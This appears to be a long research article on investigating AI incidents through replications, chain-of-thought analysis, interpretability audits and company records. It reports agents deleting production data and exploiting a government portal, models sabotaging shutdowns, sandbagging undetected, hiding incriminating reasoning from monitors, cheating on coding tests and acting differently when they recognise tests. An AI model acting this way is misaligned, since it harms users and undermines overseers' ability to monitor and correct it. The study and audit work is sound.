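Wang and colleagues corrected errors in 76 of their 253 incident records, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. They then built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them, normally three times in each version. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs.

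Wang and colleagues also report a much higher figure of 89%, which counts every replication in which at least one run did harm. In the main experiment, the five models did harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Language models then read the transcripts of the other 51 to identify what had prevented the harm. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of these without any change to the replica. The harm appeared in another 16 after further rounds, in which the builders could give the agent more turns, restore a detail from the report or remove something the report lacked. The controls received the same changes, which is a good precaution, but repeated attempts still give harm more chances to appear. Only 32 of the 108 replications reached statistical significance in the main experiment, so 89% is best read as the share of incidents that some model can be made to repeat.

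The failures to reproduce these incidents do not refute the original reports. Seven of the 12 remaining cases involved destructive actions or cloud operations, and their reports describe the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, also failed to reproduce, because Claude Haiku 4.5 called the injected requests attacks and refused them. Models have changed since some of these incidents, so a refusal today is weak evidence about the model that was running then.

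The Replit replication supports the suspected cause. Models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 control runs. But GPT-5.6-luna, one of the two OpenAI models, did no harm in 60 further runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in the commercial coding tools Codex CLI and Claude Code, asked for permission because of the freeze. A shared database is therefore much more dangerous with some models than with others. The five models were stand-ins, and it is still unknown whether the model Replit used in July 2025 was equally prone to the mistake.

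Across all the replications, differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models accounted for 2%. The Replit result shows that these overall figures may not apply to a single incident.

Whether a replica reproduces an incident can depend on the person or program that builds it. Wang and colleagues had a different model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 runs against 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident had repeated. An important finding should therefore rest on more than one replica, preferably by builders who haven't seen each other's work.

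The controls were also flawed in seven replications, including five of the 32 significant ones, because no control changed only the hazard. Other differences from the incident version may account for some of the apparent effect in those cases.

### Why the agent took the harmful step

Removing the hazard can show that it contributed to the harm, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. Wang and colleagues tested several explanations on replications that a model had already failed in at least two of three runs. Without further changes, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of runs of these replications.

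One explanation was that the agents did not understand the danger. To test this, the experimenters added a note after each tool output. In the Replit case, the note said that the tests drop the production database. Any extra note might make an agent more cautious, so in other runs they added a neutral note of the same length.

| Change | Runs with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| Neutral note | 83% to 98% |
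| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Note with the fact alone | 58% to 82% |
| Note with the fact and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

The consequence made the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other models also improved, but some still did harm in more than half of the runs, so lack of understanding only partly explained their behaviour.

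In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues studied individual failures. They took 208 harmful runs, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model generate that step again five times. They then repeated this with one edit at a time, such as removing the task's request for the step, adding a warning or deleting text from a third party. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, the Wilson intervals before and after did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place had no such effect.

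At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 runs. The test is strict enough that it would miss weaker causes, because with five choices on each side, the usual formula gives non-overlapping intervals only when harm falls from five out of five to none.

In 63 runs, removing the task's request or the pressure behind it prevented the harm, so it is worth asking who wrote the task and what they expected. In 53, a warning prevented the harm wherever it appeared, so the agent had probably missed the hazard, and someone could have told it or put a barrier in the way. In 42, the model kept choosing the harmful step despite every edit, including a warning immediately beforehand. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for 37 of those 42. Training becomes a more likely explanation for such runs, though the experiment did not test it.

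In 62 of the 118 runs, more than one edit passed, so the harm depended on several things at once. Two causes can also each be enough to produce the harm, and then changing one at a time misses both. Suppose the refund assistant has an instruction to discourage refunds and was also trained to close tickets quickly. Deleting the instruction may change nothing, because the training is enough to produce the behaviour. Swapping in a model without that training may change nothing either, because the instruction is enough. Someone who ran only these two tests would wrongly rule out both causes. When there are two serious suspected causes, it is safer to test all four combinations: both present, each alone, and neither.

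### The Medicare portal

A well-controlled replication can still reproduce the wrong event. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend". It did not notify the government until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

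In the replica by Wang and colleagues, the browser has a saved sign-in to the portal's restricted area. The five models used it in 14 of 15 runs and never entered the area in 30 control runs. If the saved sign-in had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. GPT-5.6-luna made the same mistake in 21 of 30 further runs and in none of 60 further control runs.

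But the real agent seems to have got in another way. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, "without a private account or password". That is an attack on a flaw in the server's software. The replica shows that agents will readily use a sign-in left within their reach, but it does little to explain this breach.

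The agent was also different, because it was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A closer replication would run that agent against a copy of the flawed server, with a repaired copy as the control. Services Australia and its penetration testers confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed. This shows that the hazard was reachable, but not how often an agent would exploit it. The agency had begun hardening its systems the day before, so the incident can be rerun only if it kept a copy of the unrepaired server.

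### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Changing the instructions can be as informative as changing the environment. Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. While working through a series of maths problems, the models were told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after an instruction to allow it. The cause may have been a drive for self-preservation, or it may have been unclear whether the instruction to finish the problems or the instruction to accept the shutdown took priority.

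Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and described the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage as a failure.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
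|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Explicit statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

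These results are strong evidence against a drive for survival that overrides clear instructions, at least in this setting. The clearest evidence comes from the version with the later shutdown, in which no model resisted being shut down after finishing the problems. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist at that point as earlier.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model may still have a weaker preference for survival that gives way to a clear order. Even 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of about 0.4%. The wording of the instructions also matters. Palisade's attempts at clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when DeepMind tried them, they worked less well than DeepMind's own.

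The increase from 84% to 100% can't be attributed to a single change either, because the researchers both gave the shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for problems. They had noticed that the model sometimes stopped without asking for anything, because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

A reader who commented on the article objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the model works out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing, so it resists unless an instruction outweighs that reason. If so, a clear order would stop the behaviour in one situation, but the same reasoning could still lead the model to resist in others. One of the researchers replied that the model might reason this way about its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself. Under both views,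 the model would comply once its task is done, so the experiment can't show which is right.

Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In the runs where it did not comply immediately, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge 33% of the time under the original instructions and 89% of the time after the advance warning. Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, so all these figures are a limited guide to ordinary use.

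Prompts that stress the importance of a goal may explain one kind of sabotage and not another, so each kind needs its own experimental control. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. It also describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who said their prompts contained no such language. In those experiments, Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model, with which it had a history of good interactions, in 99.7% of trials.

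### Insecure code and the question of intent

People may accuse a model's maker of building in the harm on purpose. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of a model that raised this suspicion. CrowdStrike asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks. For each task, the testers varied the system prompt's description of whom the code was for. Some versions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are politically sensitive subjects in China.

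Without such words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points.

The result is worth taking seriously because the test was large. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, which gave 250 answers per description and 30,250 in all. A language model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

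On its own, the figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, so two or three such gaps among 121 descriptions would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several descriptions, and those that made the code less secure included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. This is better evidence, because random variation would be unlikely to produce such a cluster of politically sensitive words.

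CrowdStrike also asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with several sensitive terms in the prompt, and found severe security flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. The two requests differed in more than the sensitive words, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of those words than the main test.

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's published model directly, because DeepSeek's app might add its own filters. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its chain of thought. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the trained model.

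Even so, a real difference in the code cannot show that DeepSeek intended it. The company could have trained the model to write worse code for certain groups. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that the insecure code is a side effect. A third possibility is that the training data contained worse code alongside these words. Each explanation would produce the same gap between 19% and 27.2%, so more runs would measure the gap more precisely without identifying its cause. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the reason.

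The same difficulty arises with other models. A replication identifies the conditions under which a finished model does harm, but models with very different histories can respond to those conditions in the same way. Wang and colleagues leave out incidents they could reproduce only by training a model, so their method doesn't address how a harmful tendency arose. If the refund assistant discouraged refunds under every system prompt an investigator tried, that would suggest the cause was in the trained model. The investigator would then need staff records, the grader, the training data and tests on checkpoints to find out whether the developer wanted this behaviour, rewarded it by mistake or overlooked bad examples in the data.

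## What the model's reasoning and internal states can show

Besides rerunning a system, investigators can read the text the model wrote before it acted, ask it for an explanation afterwards, or measure activity inside the network.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is most useful for what it includes. If the refund assistant wrote "the ticket closes sooner if she gives up" just before it offered a voucher, investigators would have a specific reason to examine the grader that rewarded closed tickets. If an agent quoted a freeze on changes and deleted a database anyway, they would know it had read the instruction.

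The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2025 with an experiment that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. They put hints into multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and then looked at the cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. There were six kinds of hint:

- an expert's supposed opinion
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
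- a visual pattern in the options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a description of what the automatic grader expected
- an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation

Claude acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that a chain of thought is complete.

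In the same experiment, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Investigators who suspect a flawed objective therefore can't rule out the grader as a cause just because the transcript never mentions it.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model judged that the hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier score. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

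The results also depend heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. For the hint about an expert's opinion, Young's main judge found acknowledgements in 53.9% of cases, while a second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of models, found them in 97.3%. The methods disagree too much for these percentages to show how far to trust a particular transcript. But by either method, every model left out some of the influences on its answers.

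A keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and rarely retell the reasoning. Either way, an outsider who sees only the final answers misses most of the evidence.

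*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing from work with small and medium-sized models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model reconsider an option, and the text might then accurately record the arguments that led to its answer. This is a fair objection to calling such text dishonest, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because the text still omits the influence that started the reasoning.

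Hint tests also detect only one kind of fault. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, each with its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and writes a justification for it | Add a cue that demonstrably changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
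| The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, but the words don't describe the work | Change or delete parts of the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

The second test is easy to adapt to an incident. Investigators can delete the sentence of reasoning that seems to explain a harmful step, then rerun the step using Wang and colleagues' method. If the refund assistant offers vouchers just as often without the remark about closing tickets, the remark probably wasn't driving its behaviour, unless the model keeps writing the same thought.

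Chain of thought became less dependable in some of the newest models in 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results are therefore weak evidence that Astra conceals anything in normal use, but they are a good reason to give less weight to innocent-looking reasoning from Astra than from Sol.

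According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought, so less of its reasoning has to appear as text. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. None of the three leading developers publishes results for all three kinds of fault.

Investigators should ask for the raw chain of thought, because a summary is another model's or person's interpretation. Even the raw text may be hard to read. In a report on misaligned activity by its agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. Investigators should also ask whether the developer penalised particular content in the chain of thought during training. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text without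 changing its behaviour.

### Explanations requested after the event

After an incident, people often ask the system why it did what it did, and it may reply with an apology and a reason. The model generates this reply as new text from its current context, such as the question, the earlier conversation and any logs the user has pasted in.

A language model keeps no separate record of why it took an earlier step, and ordinary use doesn't alter the trained network. In a new chat, the model has no access to the previous one unless the harness supplies it. If the old chat continues, the model can process its earlier words and actions again, much as another reader could. Because the same network is processing the same text, it might reconstruct the original reasons better than an outsider would, but its explanation may not draw on them. The harness may also have removed the original chain of thought.

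A polite assistant tends to apologise when a user is upset, whether or not it was at fault. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It lists eagerness to please among the causes of coherent but misleading explanations, and notes that a model can give different explanations for the same input on different runs.

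Investigators can easily check for this variation by asking for the explanation 20 times in separate copies of the conversation. If the refund assistant blames a missing receipt in seven copies, the shop's policy in eight and its own carelessness in five, none of those answers is strong evidence by itself. As a control, investigators can also edit a copy of the transcript so that the assistant appears to have done something it never did, then ask why it did it. If it apologises and gives an equally fluent reason, the fluency of its explanation for the real event is no evidence that the explanation is accurate.

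Consistent explanations can be wrong too, so an explanation is most useful as a prediction to test. If the assistant blames the missing receipt, investigators can add a receipt and rerun the conversation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They therefore contained real information, but most of the errors remained. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that how faithfully explanations reflect a model's reasoning depends heavily on the model and the task.

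### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

While a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model itself can record them, which usually means the developer or the user of an open-weight model.

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one thing from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers record the activations for two sets of examples, such as true and false statements, and train the probe to distinguish them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that used probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect whether the model was in a test or in real use.

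A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers can strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This method, called steering, tests the effect of an internal state, as a matched control tests the effect of the environment. Li and colleagues report that several teams steered patterns linked to recognising tests, and that the models' behaviour on safety tasks changed.

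Unlike a probe, which can find only what its makers thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might be legal language or flattery. These labels are interpretations, and a feature labelled "deception" may also respond to fiction about liars.

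### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test whether such tools help by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and then to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

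The experiment also introduced a way to get past the model's usual role by having it write the user's next message. An objective that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant may show up in the messages it writes as the user. In another exercise in 2025, teams that could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

Four teams and one model are too few for general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. At this stage, many models admitted the behaviour when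 asked. The researchers then used one of two methods to teach each model to deny it.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
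| Chat, plus many invented user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all worked through text and needed no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but they helped with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which pointed it to features about AI governance. A split this uneven would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from many as a highlight. With each of three other tools, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

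In another model, the autoencoder found features related to the input format of programming competitions. This was a good clue to the planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A human investigator or a stronger agent might have followed the clue, so these results understate what the tools could do for a more capable investigator.

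Steering towards honesty did worst because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then followed up. An investigator who obtains a confession by altering a model's internal state should therefore check it, like any other explanation, against the unaltered model's behaviour.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrated conversations and then from a stricter form of training in denial. Nobody knows which group a real system would resemble, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

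### Why a goal in the network doesn't prove intent

In all of these experiments, the auditors knew that someone had planted an objective and had to find out what it was. Investigators of a real incident usually know the behaviour and have to find out where it came from. A high success rate in an auditing game therefore does not show that the same tools can tell whether a behaviour was designed.

Several of the planted behaviours also occur in models whose makers apparently didn't want them. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained a model to flatter users, but OpenAI's GPT-4o began doing so after an update that the company thought was an improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted cheating on coding tests, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have learned from its rewards. A probe for flattery might respond in both flattering models, which would show that each represents something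 like flattery. Steering might show that this representation affects the replies, but neither method would show whether anyone had wanted the model to flatter users.

Activations may still reveal something about a behaviour's history. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that an AI agent could infer the subject of narrow training by comparing a model's activations before and after it. Investigators could use this to find out that a developer gave a model extra training on refunds, for example. But the developer might have wanted the assistant to handle refunds well, so this finding wouldn't establish the purpose of the training.

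Training data can reveal more about where a behaviour came from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

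The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use playful language but none to mention goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to training, where the reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins. It concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded because models had written some of the examples used in later training. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 having the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with those examples and one without, but this is expensive for a large model.

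The records in this case are evidence against design. OpenAI had chosen a playful style, but nothing in the data suggests that it wanted goblins in particular. The data can't show what staff knew, however. OpenAI measured the increase in November 2025, did not find it especially alarming, and traced the cause only months later. If the habit had been harmful, investigators would need to check the company's messages and decisions to find out whether it had knowingly kept the habit during those months.

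Training data can also point towards design. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by generating 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model displayed it. If investigators found 40,000 such documents about an assistant's secret loyalty to one country, an accident would be hard to believe. They would still need to know who added the documents and who approved them. Training data could also show why DeepSeek produced the insecure code that CrowdStrike obtained. Deliberately flawed code examples for Tibetan or Uyghur users would support the accusation of intent, while political training with no code in it would fit CrowdStrike's theory that the flaws were a side effect.

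The internal state of a finished model can provide evidence of what the model does and which representations are involved, but showing what its developers intended requires records from outside the network. Training data can sometimes show that someone acted deliberately, if the data has no other plausible use, though it seldom identifies the person.

### When a model recognises a test

Reruns and audits are both tests, and many models can tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models by showing them 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored highest in its family. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026)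 reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, if the models answer honestly. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed.

Spontaneous recognition of a test is harder to measure, because a model may notice the test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a model that reasons about how it will be graded or monitored from one that also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Only the second makes the result misleading, and counting a model's remarks about tests doesn't show which of the two occurred.

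Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether these choices made the model look better or worse than it is. The true share may also be higher, because models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, as Anthropic accepts in a risk report quoted by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

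People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example in Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect may differ in size on other tasks.

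Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, its programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

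The models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly interpreted the test as being about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to injected instructions. The lower rate is presumably because a model trying to resist injected instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across. OpenAI's researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

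Investigators who rerun an incident should therefore count how often the model mentions being tested, both in the reruns and in the original transcript. If the original agent treated the task as real but the copies keep doubting that it is, the harm rate in the reruns could be too high or too low. Using real prompts and tool outputs makes the reruns more realistic, but OpenAI found that models can notice small inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations. Investigators with access to the model's internals can also use steering to weaken its recognition that it is being tested and see whether the harm rate changes.

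A model may cause harm partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on an evaluation at the time. If a transcript suggests that a model held this belief, investigators can check whether it contributed to the behaviour by running the same task with and without the signs that it is a test.

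## Testing whether the designers intended or knowingly accepted the behaviour

Tests on a trained network can rarely show what its makers wanted, so investigators who suspect the behaviour was designed must examine the company's records. They look for text that calls for the behaviour, check whether the behaviour depends on that text, and find out who approved it, what the makers learned afterwards and how they responded.

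### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

People can be responsible for a result without aiming at it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts purposely if they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

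| State of mind | In the refund shop | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A manager wants fewer refunds and writes an instruction to discourage them | Text or messages that state the aim, or a bonus for reaching it |
| Knowledge | The manager reads that entitled customers are giving up, and changes nothing | Proof that the information reached the person who decided, and that the decision came later |
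| Recklessness | A tester warns that customers may give up, and the manager launches without checking | The warning, proof that someone with authority read it, and the lack of a reasonable response |
| Negligence | Nobody asks what happens to customers who stop replying | What a careful company would have tested, and proof that this one didn't |

A behaviour counts as designed only if the system's makers intended it or knew that it occurs. A reckless maker accepts the risk of the behaviour without knowing that it occurs, and a negligent maker has not considered the risk. Neither has designed the behaviour, though both may deserve blame for it.

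Designers may intend a behaviour without knowing about the harm it causes. For example, a manager may know that the assistant offers vouchers, but not that customers who accept them lose their right to a refund. In that case the vouchers were designed, but the loss of refund rights may be the result of negligence. A finding should therefore state exactly what the designers intended or knew.

Civil courts also use the word "negligence", but they use it to mean a failure to take reasonable care, whatever the defendant was thinking. A defendant found negligent in a civil court may therefore have acted in ignorance, recklessly or with full knowledge.

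### Four tests of the record

Investigators should search for text that calls for the behaviour in every version of the system prompt, the content policies, the instructions given to people who rate answers, and the training examples. The text has to match the behaviour closely. "Be persuasive" may lead an assistant to discourage refunds, but it is not an instruction to do so. Exceptions are also evidence. If a policy allows vouchers for late parcels but forbids them for faulty goods, someone must have thought about when the assistant should offer them.

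One test is whether the behaviour stops when the text that may have caused it is removed. If that text is an instruction in a system prompt, investigators can replace it with neutral text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour continues. A policy that shaped training is harder to remove, because the developer would have to train another copy of the model without it.

This test identifies a cause of the behaviour but doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A manager who wrote an instruction to produce the behaviour intended it even if the instruction had no effect. An instruction can also cause harm that its author never imagined.

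The change history usually shows which account made an edit and which account approved it. But several people may share an account, and a reviewer may approve a long document without reading the relevant passage. Earlier drafts and reviewers' comments are better evidence, because a comment on the passage shows that someone read it.

Investigators need a dated list of the warnings the makers received from tests and complaints, including who received each one and how they responded. A note in which someone accepts the harm in exchange for some benefit is the best evidence of knowledge. A lack of response is ambiguous, because the recipients may not have opened the message. A support worker who has read fifty complaints may know far more than the manager who approves the prompt, so the finding should identify who knew and whether they had the power to change the system.

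### Written permission in Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set rules for the company's AI assistant and for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the version of the report published by Global News, the standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, adds that calling a child's body "a work of art" was an acceptable reply. Reuters reported that the standards did prohibit chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

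Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about them, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic roleplay with children and said including them had been an error. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and had not revised them until Reuters asked. Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

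The standards clearly pass the test for text, but they permitted chatbots to flirt and did not require it. Permission can still affect training. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Reuters as reporting that the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. A contractor who followed it would have approved a flirtatious reply that a stricter contractor would have marked down. Nobody has published a comparison with a model trained under stricter rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

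Whether the reviewers knowingly approved the lines is harder to judge, because the document ran to more than 200 pages and they could have missed a few lines. The author is less likely to have written them by accident, since a separate limit for children under 13 suggests that somebody had considered the subject in detail. Drafts and comments could show whether the reviewers considered it too.

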